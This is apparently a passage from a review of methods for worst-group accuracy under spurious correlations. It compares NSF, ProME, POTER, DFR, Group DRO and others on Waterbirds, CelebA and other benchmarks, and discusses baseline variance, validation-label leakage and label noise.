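*Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combines inferred groups with changes to the features. It treats an image as an exception if the image's features are closer to the other class's average than to its own class's. Its method, NSF, rescales the features to reduce the difference between exceptions and typical images, then refits the classifier on equal numbers of both. In one test, worst-group accuracy rose from 72.6% to 86.9% with balanced refitting alone, 87.9% with rescaling alone, and 91.4% with both.

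*ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the training images into two halves by how clearly each image resembles its own class. It penalizes differences between the halves, as in invariant risk minimization, and then refits the last layer on group-balanced validation images. The division is coarse because only 5% of the training images show a bird against the other class's usual background, and these can make up at most 10% of either half.

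The table lists worst-group accuracy. Rows marked "older" are earlier results that the recent papers reprint. AFR is the automatic feature reweighting of Qiu and colleagues. DFR refits the last layer of an ERM network on group-balanced validation images. During training, Group DRO raises the weight of the groups with the highest loss. "Tuning" includes choosing which version of the network to keep.

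| Method | Group labels in training | Group labels in validation | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur test, Kumar | No | No | 80.8% | – | – | – |
| NSF, Li and colleagues | No | No | 91.1% | 84.3% | 79.5% | 73.1% |
| POTER | No | Reference set and tuning | 90.9% | 90.4% | 71.0% | – |
| ProME, Wang and colleagues | No | Fitting and tuning | 93.1% | 89.3% | 78.7% | – |
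| True groups, Kumar | Yes | No | 85.8% | – | – | – |
| Just Train Twice (older) | No | Tuning | 86.7% | 81.1% | 69.3% | 72.6% |
| AFR (older) | No | Tuning | 90.4% | 82.0% | 68.7% | 73.4% |
| DFR (older) | No | Fitting and tuning | 92.9% | 88.3% | 70.1% | 74.7% |
| Group DRO (older) | Yes | Tuning | 91.4% | 88.9% | 69.9% | 77.7% |

On Waterbirds, six of the nine results lie between 90.4% and 93.1%. Sagawa and colleagues report a standard deviation of 1.1 points for Group DRO's 91.4%, reflecting the limited number of test images in the worst group. Retraining with new random seeds does not remove this uncertainty, since every run uses the same test images. The order of these six methods is therefore not very informative.

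### The baseline varies by 29 points

Ordinary training should give roughly the same result in every paper, but it doesn't.

| Source of the ERM result | Network and tuning | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* | ResNet-18 | 45.9% |
| Kumar | ResNet-50, one run | 57.3% |
| Sagawa and colleagues | ResNet-50, standard settings | 60.0% |
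| Sagawa and colleagues | ResNet-50, tuned for the worst group | 63.7% |
| Liu and colleagues | Tuned for the worst group | 72.6% |
| Wang and colleagues | Reprinted | 74.9% |

The range is even wider within Sagawa and colleagues' paper. A strong penalty on large parameters lowered ERM's worst-group accuracy to 21.3%, and early stopping lowered it to 6.7%. A regularized network cannot fit every training example, and under ERM it fails first on the rare groups. The same settings helped Group DRO, which reached 84.6% with the strong penalty and 86.0% with early stopping.

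Just Train Twice reaches a final accuracy 5.9 points higher than the blur test's, but the blur test's improvement over its own baseline is 9.4 points larger. Neither figure shows which method identifies exceptions better, because nobody has run the two under the same conditions. Kumar's comparison of the blur test with true groups is more useful because both runs use the same network, starting point and length of training. In that comparison, the blur test achieves 82% of the gain that true groups provide.

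Reprinted results can also differ from reruns. AFR's widely reprinted figure is 90.4%, but rerunning it in the POTER experiments gave 88.3%.

### What validation labels contribute

A method that uses no group labels in training can still get group information through tuning. Just Train Twice, for example, works well on Waterbirds only if its first network trains for 40 to 60 epochs. Users can choose when to stop by measuring worst-group accuracy on the validation set, but this requires already knowing that the background is the problem and having it labelled in every validation image.

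As on CelebA, worst-group accuracy fell sharply when Liu and colleagues tuned for average accuracy instead. On Waterbirds, it fell from 86.7% to 62.5% for Just Train Twice and from 78.0% to 44.1% for Learning from Failure. Both lower scores are below their ERM baseline of 72.6%, but that baseline was also tuned for worst-group accuracy.

Papers differ on whether they count this use of labels. Li and colleagues list Just Train Twice and AFR as using no group labels in validation, while the ProME and POTER papers list both methods as using them. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) uses worst-group accuracy to choose the final version of every method it compares, including methods designed to work without group labels.

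The balanced validation images can also help without group labels, because a classifier that follows the background scores only 50% on them. POTER still reached 89.3% when it used the entire validation set as its reference and mean validation accuracy for tuning. The paper acknowledges that the balanced validation set probably helped. NSF needs no group labels, but it learns its rescaling on the same balanced images. In most applications, validation data would share the bias of the training data and would not help in this way. Of the recent methods in the table, only the blur test uses neither group labels nor balanced validation images.

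ProME shows how much a labelled validation set can contribute. When Wang and colleagues refitted only the network's last layer, worst-group accuracy was 73.8% using group-balanced training images and 92.5% using group-balanced validation images. On CelebA, where the smallest training group has 1,387 images, compared with 56 in Waterbirds, the figures were 87.6% and 89.4%.

Refitting also removed most of the difference in accuracy between ways of forming the two halves. Four versions of ProME had worst-group accuracies from 69.0% to 81.2% before refitting and from 90.3% to 91.6% afterwards. One of the four had no invariance penalty and still reached 90.7% after refitting. DFR, which applies the same kind of refitting to an ordinary ERM network, scores 92.9% in the main table, 0.2 points below ProME. The labelled validation images therefore seem to matter more on Waterbirds than the inferred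 environments.

A small validation set makes tuning unreliable. Just Train Twice reached 86.9% with 119 labelled Waterbirds images, but 76.0% with about 60. A set of 60 contains about seven waterbirds on land, so classifying one differently changes that group's estimated accuracy by about 15 points. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes an extreme case in which the validation set has two minority images and a long search can select a model that classifies both correctly by chance. *ShakyPrepend* (2026) found that tuning for the overall loss is often more reliable than tuning for the worst group when validation data are scarce.

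### The ranking on other datasets

ProME scores highest on Waterbirds, POTER on CelebA, NSF on CivilComments and Group DRO on MultiNLI. The methods' scores differ more on CelebA than on Waterbirds. NSF and POTER score almost the same on Waterbirds, but POTER is 6 points ahead on CelebA.

CivilComments, a collection of online comments to classify as toxic or not, has a different kind of imbalance. For each of the eight identities it tracks, such as female or Muslim, toxic comments are much rarer than harmless ones. Liu and colleagues note that balancing the two classes therefore gives about the same worst-group accuracy as Group DRO.

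Weights based on the true groups can still fail, as they did on MultiNLI, the sentence-pair task in which negation words suggest a contradiction. Sagawa and colleagues gave every group the same total weight and obtained 64.8%, slightly below ERM's 66.4%, while Group DRO reached 77.7%. The same weighting had worked well on Waterbirds, with 88.0%. Weights based only on group size don't account for some groups being harder to fit than others.

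Choosing better weights may not be enough to minimize a neural network's worst-case loss. If the loss is convex, some set of weights always leads to the classifier with the lowest worst-case loss. Neural networks have nonconvex losses, and Sagawa and colleagues give a nonconvex example with two data points where no such weights exist. The lowest possible worst-case loss in this example is 0.6, but minimizing the weighted loss gives a worst-case loss of 1.0, whatever the weights.

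### Wrong labels on Waterbirds

The POTER experiments also tested several methods with 30% of the training labels flipped at random. On Waterbirds, this leaves about 1,050 landbirds and only about 39 real waterbirds among the land images labeled "waterbird". Since 96% of these images are mislabeled, raising their weight mostly amplifies label errors.

| Worst-group accuracy with 30% wrong labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
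|---|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice | 2.7% | 15.1% | – |
| Group DRO | 52.2% | 54.8% | 50.1% |
| AFR | 52.9% | 58.8% | 63.3% |
| KNN-RAD | 68.9% | 70.2% | 62.9% |
| END | 81.8% | 77.8% | – |
| POTER | 85.3% | 78.2% | 63.1% |

KNN-RAD first corrects labels by comparing each image with its neighbours. END selects examples by predictive uncertainty. The figures for END and Just Train Twice come from an earlier paper. Neither END nor POTER treats a high loss as a sign that an example is useful, and both perform well on the image datasets. On CivilComments, POTER has no advantage over AFR, which also balances the classes.

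POTER's lead is larger when the label mistakes are concentrated in the minority groups. With 60% of the labels in those groups wrong, POTER scored 78.3% on Waterbirds and KNN-RAD scored 7.5%. At that error rate, most neighbours of a waterbird on land also have the wrong label, so using neighbours to correct labels can spread the mistakes. On CelebA, at the same error rate, POTER scored 84.8% and KNN-RAD scored 63.7%.

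These results depend on correct labels in the reference set. With correct training labels but 30% of the reference labels flipped, POTER's accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 90.9% to 82.5%. The experiments also used different reference sets for the two kinds of noise. For random mistakes, the reference included typical images as well as exceptions, so a user would need some idea of which labels are likely to be wrong.

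### What a pasted background leaves out

Waterbirds has one known cue with two values, recorded for every image. Real datasets may have cues that nobody has labelled. Vitry and colleagues looked for patterns that an ERM network seemed to use when it made mistakes. On Waterbirds, the patterns matched the backgrounds, with vegetation for landbirds and sea for waterbirds. On CelebA, they appeared to capture the length and shape of hair. Their correlation with the recorded attribute, gender, was 0.16, compared with 0.39 for the background on Waterbirds.

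Suppressing these patterns still raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 43.4% to 53.8%, so they were related to the recorded groups. But a network could also rely on a cue unrelated to those groups, and worst-group accuracy might not reveal this.

Li and colleagues' test on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, is closer to a practical application. The dataset has no designated spurious cue, and the evaluation used groups from an earlier benchmark. Worst-group accuracy was 31.2% for ERM, 60.4% for Just Train Twice, 70.2% for NSF and 74.5% for Group DRO. Inferred groups can therefore help on images that are not artificial, but a test within one dataset does not show how the classifier would perform at another hospital.

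The shift in Waterbirds is also unusually simple, because all four combinations of bird and background occur in training and only their proportions change in the test set. Weighting the groups can reproduce the new proportions. Weighting could not reproduce the shift in Beery and colleagues' camera-trap data, where the new locations had backgrounds absent from the training pictures.
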